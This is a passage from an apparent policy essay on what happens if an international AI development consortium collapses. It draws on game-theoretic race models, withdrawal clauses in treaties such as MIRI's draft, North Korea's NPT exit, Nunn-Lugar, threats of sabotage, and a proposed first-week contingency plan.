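Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the older model's assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, two states compete and the weaker one can win by luck. A state that leads by d in performance wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 1, and more than 99% if m is 10.

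One study finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Information about rivals leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart in the race, but to sacrifice safety to win if they discover they are close. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private information.

A race after a consortium's collapse could be one of the exceptions. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a lead to be more decisive when a new technology builds on an existing one, because states then know how effort turns into success. Members whose scientists had just come home from the project would have that knowledge. If they also knew how close their rivals were, they might take greater risks.

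Both of these models start with the race already under way, but inspections matter more before that, when each state is deciding whether to race. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies firms in a race that could cause a common disaster. If the risk is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. When firms cannot monitor one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the others stop first. After a collapse, members would therefore gain most from inspections that confirm whether anyone is training above the limit and reveal little about who is ahead.

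The models differ on whether a close race is more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues find that when teams know one another's skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to complete safety, so a smaller lead means more danger. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study two states that learn about a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait or use the technology. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster.

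If the states are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the laggard waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. If they are very hostile and the laggard is not far behind, it cuts corners to win, and catching up makes the race safer. Equal models could therefore reduce the danger between very hostile states but increase it between moderately hostile ones.

Stafford and colleagues also show that safety research can increase the total risk. In one example with low enmity, the states can hold back while one is ahead if using the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster. Below about 17%, both always use it. If a collapse spread the consortium's safety methods along with its models, governments might feel able to deploy systems they would otherwise have left alone. Beyond a certain level of safety, though, further improvements reduce the total risk.

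People seem to take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Their choices depended more on the state of the competition than on the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. The players were individuals in a stylised game, so the result is only suggestive for governments with advisers and parliaments.

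A collapse might also be more dangerous after the project has succeeded than before. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that states confident that superintelligence is possible are more likely to race, while moderate uncertainty makes a mutual pause rational in more cases. A consortium that built superintelligence would show everyone that it is possible.

### How much notice a departing member should give

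A withdrawal clause can protect the state that leaves or the states that stay, and the two main proposals differ on this. Finke recommends four months' notice. In Finke's scenario, an outsider that had been far behind gets enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest frontier site so far took around four months to build, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in one sample of 86 agreements.

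Finke assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth in computing power. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

MIRI's draft treaty requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, as the Outer Space Treaty and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons do. During that time, the departing state must also help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI, a condition that Scher and colleagues say goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. It must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently useless. After it leaves, the remaining members may still take action against it if it tries to build superintelligence.

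Neither four nor twelve months' notice would deter a departing state from starting work secretly before it leaves. In the calendar model's baseline case, secret work is worthwhile for a member that expects fewer than 30 more months of membership. Notice is mainly useful for giving the other members time to respond. A member with 100,000 chips needs about ten and a half months for a run of 10^27 FLOP, so it could catch up with twelve months' notice but not four, provided the treaty allowed it to start as soon as a rival gave notice.

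A long notice period also gives a departing member time to change its mind. Helfer points out that governments sometimes leave, or threaten to leave, to change an organisation from within. The United States left the International Labour Organization and the UN's cultural agency, UNESCO, and rejoined both after they had changed in ways it wanted. Members of a consortium should not assume that a notice of withdrawal means a race has begun.

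### North Korea's exit

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave with three months' notice (Finke mistakenly gives six) if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors asked to visit undeclared sites. It suspended the notice that June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

In December 2002 North Korea expelled the inspectors who were watching about 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained plutonium. The next month it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, citing American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It argued that it needed to give only one more day's notice, because it had already served the rest in 1993. It later said it had extracted the plutonium, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

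The UN Security Council responded with sanctions, but North Korea continued to build weapons. Under international law, a state that leaves a treaty remains responsible for any breaches it committed as a member, yet North Korea kept what it had accumulated under the treaty and turned it into weapons after it left. MIRI's condition addresses this weakness, since a state that had given up its chips would have nothing comparable to convert.

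### Whether a great power would accept MIRI's terms

It is hard to imagine the United States or China agreeing to forfeit its AI chips if it ever withdrew. The agreement would bind future governments, and a state without advanced chips could be at the mercy of states that still had them. The United States refused a similar sacrifice in 1946, when it would not give up its atomic bombs before international controls were in place.

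Scher and colleagues imagine a treaty between leaders who already fear that superintelligence could kill everyone, and who might therefore want to make it hard for rivals to leave. Non-members would also be unable to buy advanced chips, so a smaller country would lose little by agreeing to go without them if it left. This argument is reasonable for most countries but much weaker for the United States and China, which would run the export controls themselves. They would also be the only initial members of the council that approves the arrangements for a departing state's chips, so if either left, it would have to help supervise its own disarmament.

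The case for MIRI's terms is even weaker for a consortium, because its members join partly to gain the benefits of AI. They might accept milder terms. A departing state could keep its own chips and staff but return its part of the project's encryption key, and admit inspectors until a year after it left. The consortium could hold back the state's investment until the inspectors finished. On the earlier assumption about costs, the United States would have $520 billion at stake, but much of that money would have paid for data centres on American soil, which the United States could keep.

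MIRI's draft also mentions ways to make leaving harder that would not need the departing member's cooperation. For example, chips could need regular approval from several members to keep working, or members could place their main data centres in third countries. These measures would have to be in place before any member wanted to leave.

### What happened to Soviet weapons and scientists

The breakup of the Soviet Union in December 1991 shows how governments can deal with dangerous materials and skilled staff when the institution in charge of them disappears. Soviet nuclear weapons were spread over several new countries, and thousands of weapons scientists faced unpaid wages. The US Congress had just passed a law, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million to help move, store and dismantle the weapons. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan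 had sent the last of their warheads to Russia by the end of 1996. In 1994 the United States bought about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan and flew it out.

The scientists were harder to secure. In 1992 Russian officials stopped several dozen missile engineers who were about to fly to North Korea. That year Congress offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with expertise in weapons or other advanced technology. The International Science and Technology Center, which grew out of the Nunn-Lugar programme, paid weapons scientists to do peaceful research and kept them in contact with foreign colleagues. But it was not established until 1994, more than two years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

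That delay would be far too long for AI, so a consortium would need the money and contracts ready in advance. If it employed 2,000 researchers and promised each of them $1 million a year for two years of safety work should the project collapse, the cost would be $4 billion, or 0.4% of the $1 trillion training run in MacAskill's forecast. MIRI similarly proposes funded posts in safer research, which would also make former AI developers more expensive for other countries to hire.

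Money might buy less loyalty from consortium staff than it did in Russia, where Soviet scientists had few other offers, so modest grants made a large difference. Governments and companies would compete for consortium staff, so visas for researchers and their families might matter more than salaries, especially for researchers whose own governments wanted to force them into a national programme.

A government can buy chips and take them away, as with the uranium. A fund could pay smaller members to move their clusters into jointly guarded sites during a crisis. Buying back weights would not work in the same way, because the buyer could not be sure that a file was the only copy. The Nunn-Lugar programme also depended on successor governments that wanted American help, and a great power that had just broken up the consortium would probably refuse outside help.

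### Threatening to sabotage a breakaway programme

Members that could not persuade a state to stay might threaten to sabotage its AI programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that great powers would do this to any rival that seemed about to dominate them through AI, and calls the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state could begin with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres and their power plants. The paper suggests that governments agree in advance on how such a conflict would escalate and keep their AI facilities vulnerable to sabotage.

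MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, would write a similar threat into law. Members could use cyberattacks, seizures of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes against anyone trying to build superintelligence. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. It could not use the attack to take territory or change a government, and the council would review the attack afterwards.

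Unlike expulsion, a threat to destroy a member's secret work remains effective after the agreement has ended. Like an equal endowment, it would have to remove at least 60% of a head start's value in the baseline case, so rivals would have to convince the member that they would destroy that much of its secret work. They may be able to convince a country with one or two large data centres and few allies.

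Past sabotage and military strikes have mostly delayed nuclear programmes, not ended them. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly developed, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, but Iran's enrichment programme recovered. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium. Delaying an AI project could still be valuable if the other members used the time to negotiate.

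The threat is much less believable against a great power. Few governments would bomb data centres in the United States or China, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons. In MacAskill's plan, the United States is the member most likely to need deterring. MIRI's draft forbids members from retaliating against a justified attack, but a state that had withdrawn would no longer be bound by it.

Sabotage also requires good information just when inspections have stopped. An attacker would have to find the right buildings, tell training apart from ordinary services, and strike before the model was finished. If the state had already copied the weights elsewhere, destroying its chips would slow its use of the model but would not eliminate the model. Developers may also learn to spread training across many smaller sites.

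Openly planning to attack could make a crisis worse. A state that expected sabotage would have reason to hurry, hide its work and put data centres inside military bases. Its rivals would have reason to strike early on weak evidence. Members would do better to rely on off-switches that everyone has agreed to and tested. They could reserve sabotage for a small outsider that refused to negotiate and was close to finishing a dangerous system.

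### A plan for the first week

A contingency plan has to specify who may act, because the largest member might be the one that broke the agreement. The emergency rules would have to bar the state in breach from voting. The following plan is an original illustration.

| Trigger | Who confirms it | First day | By the end of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A founder gives notice of withdrawal | The other founders | Stop sending it new models and training code, but keep inspectors at its sites | Promise to keep the limits for 90 days and open talks with it |
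| A non-member links more than 100,000 H100s at one site | Inspectors, with evidence from two members' intelligence services | Show the evidence to every member and contact the builder | Offer the benefits of cooperation and prepare trade penalties |
| Inspectors find a forbidden training run | The chief inspector | Demand that the run stop and ask the government to explain | Hear the explanation, then vote on penalties |
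| Someone copies the weights | The project's head of security | Cut remote access, replace the keys and warn members what the model can do | Ask cloud companies to search for the copy, and protect the systems it could attack |
| A host keeps inspectors or staff out for 24 hours | Any three other founders | Vote on using the kill switches and secure the copies elsewhere | Bring staff out, start paying them from the fund and restart at another site |

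The 90-day promise matters most, because a member that believes the others have already started training runs will start one too. A member with a million chips could finish a run in two months, so inspectors would have to be at the largest sites every day instead of relying on MIRI's quarterly register. The founders should sign the promise separately when they join, so that it still binds them if the main treaty fails.

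Those three months would also give members time to agree on something smaller. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares some of its knowledge and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Both sides can prefer to keep such a pact even without outside enforcement. But when the rewards for leading are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. If the United States left with half of the project's chips, the gap might already be too large.

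A consortium could borrow the dispute deadlines in Scher and colleagues' draft. A government would have 36 hours to acknowledge an accusation and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. MIRI would also let the technical body tighten the compute limits immediately for 30 days unless the council objected. The planned US-China channel for AI incidents might carry the first messages, if both governments were still willing to use it.

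Some alarms will be false. If each of nine founders had a 2% chance a year of setting one off by mistake, the consortium would have a false alarm about once every six years. The first day's steps should therefore be easy to undo, because a government can forgive a week without new models much more readily than the destruction of its chips.
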